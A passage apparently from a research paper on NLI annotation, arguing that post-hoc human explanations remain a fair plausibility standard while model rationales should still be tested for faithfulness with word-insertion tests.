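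The possibility that people think of an explanation only after choosing a label matters much less when the question is whether a rationale is any good. "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" is a good reason for contradiction even if its author thought of it after choosing the label. Other people can check it against the two sentences, as VariErr's annotators did in their second round. Human explanations therefore remain a reasonable standard for judging plausibility and the range of readings that an item allows.

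The objection also doesn't excuse unfaithful rationales. Someone who relies on a model's reason may want to know whether the same model will handle the next item correctly, and a good argument that played no part in choosing the label doesn't help them predict that. Models are also easier to test than people. A researcher can change one word in an item and give it to a model again without the model remembering the first attempt, while an annotator would probably remember the item and notice the change. The insertion tests don't require human explanations, so researchers could run them on the same rationales that people rate for validity and report the two results separately.
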